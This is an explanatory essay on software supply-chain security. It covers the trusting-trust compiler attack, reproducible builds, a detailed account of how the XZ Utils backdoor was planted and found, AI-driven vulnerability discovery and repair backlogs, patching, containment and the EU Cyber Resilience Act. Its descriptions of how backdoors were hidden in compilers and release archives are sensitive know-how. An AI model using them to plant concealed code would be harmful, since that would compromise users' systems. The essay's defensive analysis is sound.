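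1. Change the compiler so that it recognizes the source code of the Unix login program and adds a secret password to the binary. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the trick.
2. Add a second trick, so that the compiler also recognizes its own source code and inserts both tricks into the new compiler. This works because people use the old compiler to build the next one.
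3. Compile this version once, install the binary, and delete both tricks from the source.

The compiler and the login program now have clean source code, but every compiler built with the altered binary contains the tricks, and every login program it builds accepts the secret password. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes on the lecture, reports instead that someone noticed the compiler growing by one byte every time it compiled itself, which would mean that a mistake in the attack exposed it.

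### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's test for such an attack needs a second compiler, *T*, preferably by different people. Call the suspect binary *A* and its published source code *s*. The tester compiles *s* with *T*, then uses the resulting compiler to compile *s* again:

*A*₁ = *s* compiled by *T*

*A*₂ = *s* compiled by *A*₁

*A*₁ contains different instructions from *A* because *T* translates *s* differently. But if *A* is a faithful build of *s*, *A*₁ and *A* should behave identically. They should therefore produce the same output from the same input, so *A*₂ should be identical to *A*, bit for bit. The suspect compiler never runs while the tester makes *A*₂, so it can't interfere.

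If the two differ, either *A* contains something that is not in its source, or one of the method's assumptions has failed, as may happen if the compiler writes the current time into its output. *T* can contain tricks as long as none of them affect this test. To be safe from the test, an attacker would have to compromise several unrelated compilers. Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small C compiler called tcc, using the much larger GCC as *T*.

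A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source. If the source has a flaw, the binary has it too. The work is also too difficult for most users, so Wheeler suggests that a few trusted organizations do it and publish the results.

Other developers reduce the amount of code they have to trust at the start. Guix, a version of Linux, has a chain of compilers that begins with a 357-byte program, according to Malka (2025) in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*.

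### Rebuilding what people download

Most people download binaries that somebody else compiled. An attacker who controls the build computer can add a backdoor without touching the public source code. Reproducible builds make this detectable because compiling the same source always gives exactly the same file, so anyone can compile it and compare the result with the download.

The comparison can fail because of small differences, such as a date stored in the file or the order of files in an archive. A build can also depend on the internet. Reproducible Builds (2026), a monthly report from the project that promotes the method, describes conflicting results for the search tool grep. One server had recorded it as reproducible, but a user's rebuild came out different because the process downloads translations that change over time.

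In May 2026, Debian stopped accepting new packages that cannot be reproduced into the version it is preparing for release (*bits from the release team*, 2026). The same applies to updates that make a package unreproducible, although Debian may grant exceptions. While Debian was still testing the previous version, over 95% of it was already reproducible on ordinary 64-bit PCs, according to a note by van Baal-Ilić on Debian's news site.

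Debian now tries to reproduce the files it distributes. Its earlier tests built each package twice on test machines, which could show that a package was reproducible but not that the official copy had not been tampered with.

Reproducibility varies widely across other collections. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, rebuilt 709,816 packages from the Nix collection and found that between 69% and 91% were identical, with the share rising between 2017 and 2023. The share is far lower for Python's public collection. Dietrich, White and colleagues (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, used two automatic tools to try to rebuild 10,449 popular releases, leaving out those with parts that are harder to reproduce. One tool built 68% of the releases, and 15.4% of its results were identical to the published files. The other built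 57%, and 19.1% of its results were identical.

Many of the differences were harmless. Dietrich and colleagues wrote a program that ignores the kinds they consider safe, and it matched 60% and 79% of the rebuilds that used the same source. Ignoring these differences makes the check more useful but weaker, since an attacker may try to hide something among them.

A rebuild also reproduces every flaw in the source, so two untampered builds of OpenSSL in 2013 would have matched and both would have contained the Heartbleed vulnerability.

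### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of file compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In early 2024, someone put a backdoor in it that got past reviewers and automated tests. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers without logging in.

Lasse Collin had maintained xz for years as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs how a contributor using the name Jia Tan took over much of the work.

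| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch |
| April to June 2022 | Two other names, probably invented, complain about slow progress and press Collin to share control |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan can change the code directly |
| July 2023 | Jia Tan switches off fuzzing of a feature the backdoor will need |
| February 23–24, 2024 | Jia Tan adds the hidden code and releases version 5.6.0 |
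| March 4, 2024 | Users of Red Hat's systems start seeing memory errors |
| March 9, 2024 | Jia Tan releases version 5.6.1, with the backdoor changed to avoid the errors |
| March 28–29, 2024 | Andres Freund reports the backdoor, first privately and then in public |

Jia Tan hid the attack in two places. Most of it was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. Such files are normal in a compression project, and nobody can read them as text. The rest was a few altered lines in a script that helps build the program. That version of the script was only in the release archive, the package of source code that Linux distributors download.

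When a distributor built XZ from the archive, the script unpacked the hidden code and added it to the liblzma library. Debian, Fedora and some others had modified their remote-login program, sshd, to report its status to another part of the system, which made it load liblzma. The backdoor then replaced the function that checks a visitor's key. Anyone with the attacker's private key could send commands to the server, while everyone else logged in normally.

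Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 with the old one. By then the backdoor had been out for about five weeks, but mostly in test versions of Linux.

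Otto Kekalainen, a Debian developer, later repeated the checks that a diligent packager might make. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, he concludes that nobody could reasonably have spotted the backdoor. Release archives often contain long, machine-generated scripts that are missing from the repository. One small clue was that the altered script was labelled version 30, while the genuine one was version 3.

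The fuzzing might have had a better chance, but its operators let each project's maintainers decide what to test. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how, when Jia Tan asked to switch off part of the tests, a program labeled the request as ready to accept because it came from a recognized maintainer. The attacker's trusted position included control over a check on the code.

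### What would have stopped it

An ordinary reproducible-build check would have missed the XZ backdoor, because everyone who rebuilt the software from the same archive would have got the same compromised library. One of Jia Tan's first patches fixed an apparent problem with reproducibility.

Malka proposes building the program twice, once from the archive and once from the public repository, and comparing the results. In his test on NixOS, another version of Linux, the two libraries were at first identical because the backdoor activated only when it detected a Debian or Red Hat style of build, and NixOS uses neither. When Malka imitated one of those builds, the library from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger. The method therefore detects a backdoor like this only if someone runs it under the conditions the attacker chose for activating it.

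A simpler rule would be to stop using release archives. In a Debian mailing-list discussion from April 2024, Vincent Bernat objected that the attacker would then have put the whole backdoor in the repository. Someone replied that more developers build and test from the repository, so one of them might have noticed sooner. Both points seem right, so the rule would have made the attack harder but not impossible.

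*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) suggests separating the stages of a build, so that a script running in one stage can't add code from the test files in another. This would have kept the backdoor out of liblzma however well Jia Tan disguised it, but developers would have to adapt builds that rely on mixing the stages.

Lins and colleagues also discuss paying maintainers, verifying their identity and requiring a second person to approve changes. A second approver would help less against a group that can create fake contributors. Another unknown contributor, "Hans Jansen", supplied the feature that the backdoor later used and then urged Debian to adopt the new version.

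### Lists of components

After Freund published his findings, others needed to know whether they were running the affected versions. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) compares SBOMs to the build records that Debian designed in 2014.

An SBOM has to include indirect dependencies. The original sshd doesn't use XZ, so an inventory based on its source code would have missed the danger on Debian. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis that found nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages using XZ Utils, too many to trace by hand in an emergency.

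Without good inventories of the components in their products, manufacturers have to investigate which products a flaw affects, as they did with the network flaws that Forescout found with AI in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* reports that Siemens had identified affected building controllers in three product lines, while other manufacturers were still investigating. With a complete inventory, manufacturers could do most of that work by searching for the affected component's name.

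An inventory of components doesn't show whether they are safe. It can also miss copied code, such as the function that entered FreeBSD under a slightly different name. And it can raise false alarms. For example, NixOS users had the compromised version of XZ but no working backdoor. Somebody has to update the inventory with every release, or it will soon be wrong.

### Memory-safe languages

Android's developers increasingly write new code in memory-safe languages, which stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory it is supposed to use. These languages would not have stopped the XZ attacker, who added harmful code on purpose.

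Most memory-safe languages let programmers switch the protection off. In Rust, programmers mark the unprotected passages with the word "unsafe". Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic's model found a flaw in one such passage of a virtual machine monitor, a program that lets several cloud customers share one computer. A malicious customer could write outside the permitted memory and probably crash the computer for everyone on it. The model failed to build an exploit that did more.

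Rewriting the monitor more carefully would not remove all of its unsafe code, because a program that controls hardware has to work with raw memory addresses at some point. But auditors can start by searching for the passages marked as unsafe. They may also have to read the safe code, since an unsafe passage can fail when safe code passes it a wrong number.

The main cost is the conversion of old code, since a rewrite takes work and can introduce new mistakes of other kinds.

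### Mathematical proof

In formal verification, people write an exact description of what a program should do and then prove that the program always does it. A computer checks each step of the proof. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia verified in 2009.

"seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel" (2009) presents a proof that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. This rules out buffer overflows, null dereferences and many other mistakes for every possible input, including those an attacker chooses. Testing had found 16 defects in the code before the proof began, and the proof exposed another 144.

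The original proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and about 600 lines of lower-level code were correct. A later proof covered the step from C to the binary on one type of processor, so users of that version no longer had to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that seL4 can stop programs from reading each other's data, but they don't cover leaks through timing, which Spectre and Meltdown use to extract secrets.

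The specification can also be wrong. Suppose the designers of Horizon had specified that each key press records a delivery of cash. A proof could then have shown that the software met its specification while it charged a subpostmaster four times for the same £8,000.

seL4's proof took about 20 person-years, including developing tools and methods, for only 8,700 lines of C. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. Later changes to the code may require changes to the proof.

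AI could greatly reduce the effort of proving that software meets its specification. Nobody has to trust the model that writes a proof, because a separate program checks it and rejects any step that doesn't follow. This makes proofs safer to delegate than security reviews, where a model may overlook a flaw. People would still have to decide what the software should do and check carefully that the specification matches.

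### What an audit covers

Most software has no such proof, so its users rely on audits by people. These audits vary in what they cover. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for Quarkslab's two-month audit of PHP, whose organizers had to choose a few areas out of hundreds of thousands of lines of code. PHP Architect's *PHP Security in 2025* (2025) lists their priorities, including database connections, encryption, passwords and the code that reads web requests.

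The auditors found 27 issues, 17 of which affected security, and rated two of those as high severity. They found one by considering an unusual case, in which the database server is the attacker. PHP trusted the server's description of its data, so a malicious server could make PHP reveal part of its own memory.

The modest total was fair evidence about the areas Quarkslab examined, but PHP Architect was too generous in treating it as a "dramatic validation" of how far PHP's security had come. The priorities in the article don't include PHP's handling of its memory limit, the source of the PHP2Shell flaws. A developer came across that problem later, while fixing one of the audit's findings.

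An audit report is most useful if it lists the version, the parts examined, the kinds of attack considered and the time spent, so that customers can see what the auditors did not check. The report also goes out of date as the code changes.

### Open code, closed code and AI

A company can have closed-source software audited by showing the source code to an auditor in private. Wheeler's method then lets the auditor publish a fingerprint of the approved binary. Customers can use it to confirm that they received the same file, although they have to trust the auditor's judgment. Kekalainen therefore goes a little too far in arguing that people can trust only open-source software, on the grounds that outsiders can't audit the rest.

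AI has weakened the usual argument against publishing code, which is that it helps attackers find flaws. Closed programs were partly protected by the labor of working out what a binary does, and AI has greatly reduced that labor. Carlini and colleagues say their model could write exploits for closed-source software. Forescout's system searched compiled programs after other tools had reconstructed an approximate version of the code. According to Help Net Security, this cost about six times as much as searching source code, took about twice as long and could produce more false alarms.

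At that ratio, a search that costs $1,000 with the source would cost $6,000 without it, which many attackers could still afford. A company that keeps its code secret and searches it thoroughly still has an advantage, because it pays less to search than attackers do. If the company doesn't search, secrecy mostly discourages outsiders who would have reported what they found. With open code, attackers and helpful researchers both pay the lower price, and security depends more on whether the maintainers can keep up with the reports.

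The sixfold difference comes from one team's work on network software, and it will probably shrink as the tools improve. Secrecy would then delay attackers less, but customers still could not check the product themselves.

The XZ project's openness let an attacker using a false name join it and eventually control its releases. It also let Freund, who described himself as "not a security researcher", trace a half-second delay to a single line in a build script. If XZ had been a closed product, he could still have noticed the delay and studied the binary, but he could not have compared the release with its source code.

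## Designing systems that can be patched, contained and withdrawn

Linux distributors dealt with the XZ backdoor quickly because they could revert to an older version of the library. Most flaws have no safe older version, so somebody has to write a fix and everyone affected has to install it. That can take months, and the people who design and run systems have to plan for that time.

### Where a flaw waits

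A maintainer who receives a report has to check that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is. One person writes a fix, another reviews and tests it, and the project releases it. Distributors such as Ubuntu then build the fix into their own packages, and operators install it on their machines. Other work can delay each of these steps.

Writing a fix is often quicker than disclosing the vulnerability. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,951 CVEs and found that 3,228, or 15%, had left traces in a project's records more than a year before publication. In a sample of 94 of these, the median time was 9 days to a fix and 619 days to public disclosure. The most common causes of delay were late reports to the US vulnerability database, misjudged severity, and projects without active maintainers.

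Late disclosure matters even if the fix is ready. Operators may put off an update if nobody tells them it closes a security hole, while an attacker can find the hole by reading the changed code. The 619-day figure describes only the slow cases, though, and most flaws are handled faster.

Installing a fix can also involve more than running an update. On November 12, 2026, the developers of PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, released fixes for 52 vulnerabilities and more than 140 other bugs. Several of the bugs could have corrupted existing indexes and backups, so some administrators then had to rebuild damaged indexes and take a new full backup, according to Help Net Security's *PostgreSQL security update fixes 52 vulnerabilities, ends support for PostgreSQL 14* (2026).

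### When reports arrive faster than fixes

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats repair as a queue. Usable reports join it, fixes leave it, and the backlog stays under control only if, on average:

usable reports per month < fixes per month

The number of usable reports each month is *θ* × *k* × *λ* × *U*, where *U* is the number of flaws still hidden, *λ* is the share of them that people used to find each month, *k* is how many times faster AI makes the search, and *θ* is the share of reports that maintainers can act on.

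Suppose a program has 1,000 latent flaws, its maintainers can fix 25 a month, every report is usable and nobody adds new flaws. People used to find 2% of the hidden flaws each month, or 20 at first, so the maintainers kept up. Any tool that speeds up the search by more than a quarter will create a backlog. Now suppose AI raises the rate to 10% a month. After *t* months:

still hidden = 1,000 × e^(−0.1*t*)

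waiting for a fix = 1,000 × (1 − e^(−0.1*t*)) − 25*t*

| Months | Still hidden | Waiting for a fix | Total unfixed | Total unfixed at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 549 | 301 | 850 | 887 |
| 14 | 247 | 403 | 650 | 756 |
| 24 | 91 | 309 | 400 | 619 |
| 39 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 458 |

The backlog peaks near 400 after 14 months and clears after about 39. By then about 20 flaws remain hidden, compared with about 460 at the old rate.

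With the faster search, the program has fewer unfixed flaws from the first month on, but it may not be safer the whole time. At month 14, 403 of its flaws are known to somebody, and a report can leak. If a flaw in the queue is more than about 1.3 times as likely to be attacked as a hidden one, the program is in more danger at that point than it would have been without AI. If attackers have the same search tools, they can find hidden flaws too, which makes the faster search look better.

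More repair capacity helps a great deal. With 50 fixes a month instead of 25, the backlog peaks near 150 after seven months and clears after 16.

New code makes the backlog of flaws awaiting repair last longer. If programmers add 10 flaws a month, the backlog at the original repair rate peaks near 480 after 18 months and takes about five years to clear. The number of hidden flaws then settles at around 100, compared with 500 at the old search rate. If programmers add 30 flaws a month, the backlog eventually grows by five a month indefinitely, at any search rate. Maintainers can stop this growth only by fixing more flaws, introducing fewer, or deleting code.

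In Faghani's model, an overload also makes people worse at sorting reports, so a dangerous flaw may be fixed after trivial ones. The worked example leaves this out and assumes every flaw takes the same time to fix.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) adds attackers to the model of flaws queueing for repair. In one version, each attacker working on a flaw attracts others, so their number can grow exponentially until the flaw is fixed. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if that growth is slower than both the rate at which defenders discover a flaw and their spare repair capacity (the rate of fixes minus the rate of new flaws). Otherwise, a few flaws that wait a very long time make the average infinite. In a second version, attackers gradually lose interest, and the average stays finite.

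Both versions give the same rule for dividing a fixed budget. If a unit of search costs the same as a unit of repair, defenders do best when their discovery rate equals their spare repair capacity. A company that spends its whole AI budget on finding flaws has probably divided it badly.

### The backlogs of 2026

In April, when Anthropic announced the vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them, partly because the discoveries were so recent. By early November, Anthropic knew of fixes for about 12% of the vulnerabilities it had reported.

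Much of the work comes before anyone writes a fix. Microsoft's scan of parts of the Linux kernel, from late May to mid-June, produced 26,502 raw findings, according to a summary on NewsBreak. Zhang counts 59 reports to the kernel's developers, about one for every 450 raw findings. Those reports had led to 38 accepted fixes by November 11. The lab also demonstrated eight ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine. ITPro says the project took one researcher and one intern three months.

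That ratio shows how much work Microsoft would have passed on to the kernel's developers by sending them every finding. It isn't an error rate, because some findings may have been duplicates or minor bugs, and two people could hardly have examined all of them closely.

OpenAI paid for more of the work itself. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that the company's agents found more than 2,300 possible Linux kernel flaws in 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them. After removing duplicates and mistakes, OpenAI had 948 flaws that let a user gain extra privileges, and it drafted a patch for each. The project used about $1.21 million in computing credits, or roughly $1,300 per flaw. Kernel developers had fixed 61 of the flaws by the time OpenAI finished its analysis.

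Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, explain why cheap searches don't make repairs cheap. In their accounting:

cost per accepted fix = (search + checking + preparing the fix + maintainers' review) / number of real flaws

Suppose a search costs $10,000 and produces 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are real. Checking each candidate takes one hour at $100 an hour, and each real flaw needs ten hours of repair and review at the same rate. The total is $210,000, or $2,100 per fix. If the search became free, each fix would still cost $2,000.

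Companies can assign people to triage and patch vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that every finding about the company's own products has an owner, a triage process and a target monthly release. Many open-source projects have none of these.

The Linux kernel is better staffed than most projects, but reports to its private security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* describes most of the reports as solid, but different people kept sending the same ones. Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May and asked people to send patches with their reports.

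In November the Linux kernel team revised its rules so that people who find a bug with AI post the fix publicly and send the code that triggers the bug privately to the maintainers. According to the guide, as quoted by Help Net Security, several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day", so secrecy would protect nobody. It's FOSS's *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* adds that public fixes go through automatic tests that private ones skip.

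A public fix still shows attackers where to look, and leaving the exploit out of the description won't stop someone whose AI model can write one. Distributors may need weeks to deliver the fix, so the rule is risky for the occasional bug that only one person has found.

The PostgreSQL developers postponed version 19 from October 29 to November 19. In a post quoted by Phoronix's *PostgreSQL 19 Running Behind Schedule Due To AI/LLM Burden*, developer Robert Haas explained that there were more bugs to fix and that repairing older versions took time away from reviewing the new one. AI models can draft fixes, he wrote, but people still have to review them, and "those humans have not gotten any smarter between 2025 and 2026". According to *La sortie de PostgreSQL 19 est reportée*, the team also removed eight to ten major features from the release.

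The number of reports exaggerates the danger. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) notes that most of the kernel's CVEs are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and features. AI also appears to be starting to help with repairs. In November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, the maintainer of the kernel's Berkeley Packet Filter said it was receiving more AI-written fixes than AI-written reports. Torvalds thought most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point.

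### Delivering the fix

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, responded to the flood by changing its release schedule. It used to issue regular kernel updates every four weeks and security fixes every two. It is moving to overlapping two-week cycles, so a new kernel comes out every week. In the first week of each cycle, Canonical builds the kernel and checks that it starts, and in the second it tests the kernel on many kinds of hardware.

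Customers who need fixes sooner can install the Ubuntu kernel after the first week. Help Net Security's *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule* (2026) notes that they then bear the risk of any faults in it. Canonical also aims to publish a workaround within 24 to 48 hours of disclosure, where a safe one exists.

Automatic updates remove the long wait for people to install patches themselves. They also spread mistakes, such as CrowdStrike's faulty file, so careful suppliers send an update to a small group of machines first. If an update crashes one machine in 500, a trial on 100 machines has only an 18% chance of revealing the problem. A trial on 1,000 has an 86% chance, and one on 3,000 is almost certain to reveal it. The trial group also has to resemble the rest of the machines. If it includes no hospital computers, for example, a fault that affects only those computers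 won't show up.

Every stage of a trial leaves the remaining machines vulnerable for longer. A week of trials does little harm when the flaw is minor, but attackers were trying to exploit the PHP flaws within an hour of the fix. A supplier can shorten the trial in urgent cases if machines can undo a bad update by themselves. Many Android phones keep two copies of the operating system and install an update on the copy that isn't running. If the new copy fails to start, the phone goes back to the old one. Keeping two copies takes extra storage, and a phone that goes back to the old copy still has the flaw.

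The update channel is itself a trusted component. A computer normally accepts an update if it carries the supplier's digital signature, so anyone who controls the signing key or the machine that builds the update can run code on every customer's computer. In 2020 hackers put a backdoor into updates for Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. The signatures were genuine, and up to 18,000 customers installed the updates.

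Suppliers can require several people to sign each update, so that one stolen key isn't enough to release a malicious one. Computers should also refuse an old version presented as new, because an attacker could use it to bring back a flaw that the supplier has fixed. In an emergency, though, a required signer may be unavailable, and a ban on old versions can prevent the supplier from withdrawing a bad update by going back to the previous version.

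Automatic updates are the better choice for most people, because attackers exploit known flaws far more often than they take over an update channel. A person who never installs updates avoids attacks like SolarWinds, which spread through a software update, but remains exposed to every published flaw.

### Replacing a cipher

An encryption method can fail without any mistake in the software, so designers often let two computers agree on one of several methods when they connect. Operators can then switch off any method that turns out to be weak. Estonia could repair its identity cards without replacing the chips because the chips also supported a second kind of key.

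But every extra method adds code that can go wrong. Old methods also tend to remain available so that old equipment keeps working, and a weak one is harmless only as long as nobody can force both sides of a connection to use it. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using deliberately weak encryption left over from US export rules of the 1990s.

WireGuard, a program for private network connections, offers no choice of cipher. This makes the program simpler and prevents attackers from tricking it into using a weaker cipher. But if its cipher is broken, everyone has to install a new version, and users can't switch to another cipher while they wait. This design suits programs that people update often. A satellite or an electricity meter that will be in use for 20 years probably needs a choice of ciphers, with a date after which it stops accepting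 the old ones.

### Limiting what a flaw can reach

Containment limits the harm from flaws that nobody has fixed or even found. The principle of least privilege is that a component should have only the powers it needs for its task. A messaging app, for example, can open pictures in a separate process that has no access to the network or the user's files. An attacker who sends a malicious picture needs a second flaw to escape that process.

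Segmentation limits the spread of an intrusion by restricting which machines on a network can connect to each other. An intrusion keeps spreading if each compromised machine leads, on average, to the compromise of more than one other before somebody contains it. If every machine can reach ten others and has a 15% chance of compromising each, the average is 1.5 and the intrusion grows. Cutting that chance to 6% lowers the average to 0.6, so the intrusion usually dies out.

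Faghani simulated 260 connected systems, a few of which had many connections, with the search for flaws running eight times faster than before. The simulation compared doubling repair capacity with segmentation, which cut the strength of the connections by 60%.

| | Faster repair | Segmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed flaws per system | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Risk score (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

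According to the paper's abstract, segmentation can work better than faster repair in networks like this one. In the paper's results, however, faster repair worked better, and adding segmentation to it brought only a small further gain.

The reason seems to be the model's formula for a system's susceptibility to attack from a neighbor, 1 − e^(−0.55*B*), where *B* is the number of unfixed flaws. Susceptibility is about 0.38 for a backlog of 0.88 and 0.17 for a backlog of 0.33. Faster repair therefore reduced the spread by more than half, almost as much as segmentation did, and also made the first break-in less likely.

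All these numbers are invented, and different strengths could reverse the result, so they can't show which strategy a real company should prefer. A company also can't speed up a repair that someone else has to make, and segmentation works against flaws that nobody has reported.

Staff have to maintain containment rules, and a rule that is too strict stops legitimate work. Administrators then add exceptions, often in a hurry, and forget to remove them. Some components are also hard to isolate because so many other systems depend on them. A login server has to accept connections from the whole company, so an attacker who takes it over may be able to cross most of the internal barriers.

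Operators can sometimes contain a flaw while they wait for the fix. In spring 2026 researchers disclosed a Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail, which let an ordinary user gain administrator rights. Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026) describes an interim update that switched off the affected part of the kernel while the team prepared the fix. The update could do this because that part was a separate module. Anyone who relied on the module temporarily lost the use of it.

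### Doing without the component

Governments that switched off their websites during the PHP crisis accepted a loss of service in exchange for safety. Deciding to shut down a system is easier if people have another way to do its work. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the grid's control computers. The electricity companies sent technicians to the substations to operate the equipment by hand and restored power within hours. The outage would have lasted longer if the grid had lacked manual controls or staff who knew how to use them.

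If nobody has tried a fallback, its lack of recorded failures is little evidence that it works. The phone list may be out of date, or the backup may depend on the login server that has just failed. Netflix tests for such problems by shutting down some of its servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. A hospital has to be more careful, but it can run one ward on paper for a morning. Rehearsals take staff time and sometimes cause small failures.

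Operators also need to decide in advance who may order a shutdown and on what evidence. Otherwise people will argue about this during the emergency, and those who would lose money from a shutdown will probably argue hardest.

### End of life

Maintainers can't support every old version forever. PostgreSQL's update of November 12 was the last for version 14, so anyone who stays on it will receive no more fixes. Announcing the end date years ahead lets operators plan the move. Canonical, for instance, offers up to ten years of maintenance for some versions of Ubuntu. Long support is convenient for customers, but someone has to adapt each fix to every old version, which leaves less capacity for other repairs.

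Removing little-used code takes less work. According to TechSpot, kernel maintainers deleted a group of old drivers in 2026, along with all the code for ISDN, a digital telephone system that few people still use. The deleted code had contained dozens of numbered vulnerabilities. Anyone who still needs it will have to stay on an older kernel or maintain the deleted code themselves.

Physical devices often stay in use after their makers stop supporting them. Some of the network software that Forescout searched with AI runs in discontinued products whose makers no longer exist, so there is nobody to write a fix. In January 2024 the US government announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had removed malware from hundreds of small office routers that Chinese state hackers were using. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that the companies no longer supported. The FBI also gave the routers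 temporary protection, but it could not repair them, and restarting a router removed the protection.

The owner of such a device has a few options:

- Put it behind another device that filters its traffic, which helps only if the filter recognizes the attack.
- Disconnect it from the network, and lose whatever functions need a connection.
- Install software from volunteers, if the hardware allows it and somebody has written some.
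- Replace it, which may be wasteful or very expensive.

Some systems are almost impossible to replace. The American company Second Sight stopped supporting its artificial retinas around 2020, leaving more than 350 people with implants that nobody would update or repair.

Makers can deposit their source code with a third party, which releases it if the company closes. The code alone may not be enough, because many devices accept only updates signed with the maker's key. For those devices, the deposit must also include the key or a way to replace it, but whoever holds the key can attack every device that trusts it.

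### Paying for repairs

Bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, made sense when finding flaws was the scarce skill. The developers of curl, a free program for transferring data, announced the end of theirs in January 2026 because of a flood of useless AI-written reports. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug hunters have ruined Linux security mailing list* reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, which covered many open-source projects, also stopped paying rewards. Funding maintainers, reviewers and release testers would now do more than bounties to reduce the backlog of reported flaws.

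Large companies can hire people to fix flaws. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to fix those that Mythos had found, according to *La sortie de PostgreSQL 19 est reportée*. A volunteer project can't do this, and even with funding it needs time to find people who understand its code. PHP's maintainers had a grant for a new security team five months before the October crisis and were still short of staff when it began. A sponsor may also pay for the features it wants and neglect the old code that everyone depends on.

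### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has made some of these practices compulsory. Its Cyber Resilience Act came into force in December 2024 and applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network. It excludes some products with their own safety rules, such as cars and medical devices.

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, including in products sold before that date. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The requirement doesn't cover flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, which include most of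 the thousands that AI searches find.

The main requirements apply to products placed on the market from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to:

- sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities
- provide free security updates for as long as people are expected to use the product, which normally means at least five years
- switch on automatic security updates by default where that is suitable, and let users turn them off
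- keep a list of the product's components, covering at least the direct ones
- tell buyers the month and year in which support will end.

A company that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

If a company with a long repair queue searches its product thoroughly, the rule against known flaws may stop it from selling the product until it has fixed what it found, while a competitor that looks less carefully can go on selling. The Act's requirement for regular security tests is meant to prevent this, but authorities will find it much easier to see that a company ignored a report than that it searched badly.

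The Act can do little about devices whose manufacturer no longer exists. A manufacturer that is closing down has to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers, but it can't be required to write patches after it has closed.

In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation and other open-source organizations warned that the first draft would discourage people from publishing free code. The Python Software Foundation feared it could become liable for commercial products it had never seen or earned money from.

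Lawmakers changed the text in response. Developers who publish free software without making a business of it are now exempt. Foundations that support software for commercial use have lighter duties as "stewards" and can't be fined. A company that uses a free component has to check it with due care, report any flaw it finds to the maintainers, and share its fix if it writes one. If companies do share their fixes, some of the repair work will move from volunteers to the businesses that profit from their code.

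One remaining objection is that the line between a hobby and a business is unclear for a developer who sells support or receives regular payments from sponsors. Another is that manufacturers may send volunteers long questionnaires to satisfy their own duty of care. Volunteers do not have to answer, but declining also takes time.

Security experts raised a separate objection in an open letter in October 2023. They argued that a report made within 24 hours would often describe a flaw that has no fix yet, so the authorities would hold a collection of unfixed flaws that spies would like to steal or use. The final Act lets authorities delay passing on a report in special cases. The experts had also asked for a ban on governments using what they learn for surveillance, but the Act doesn't include one.
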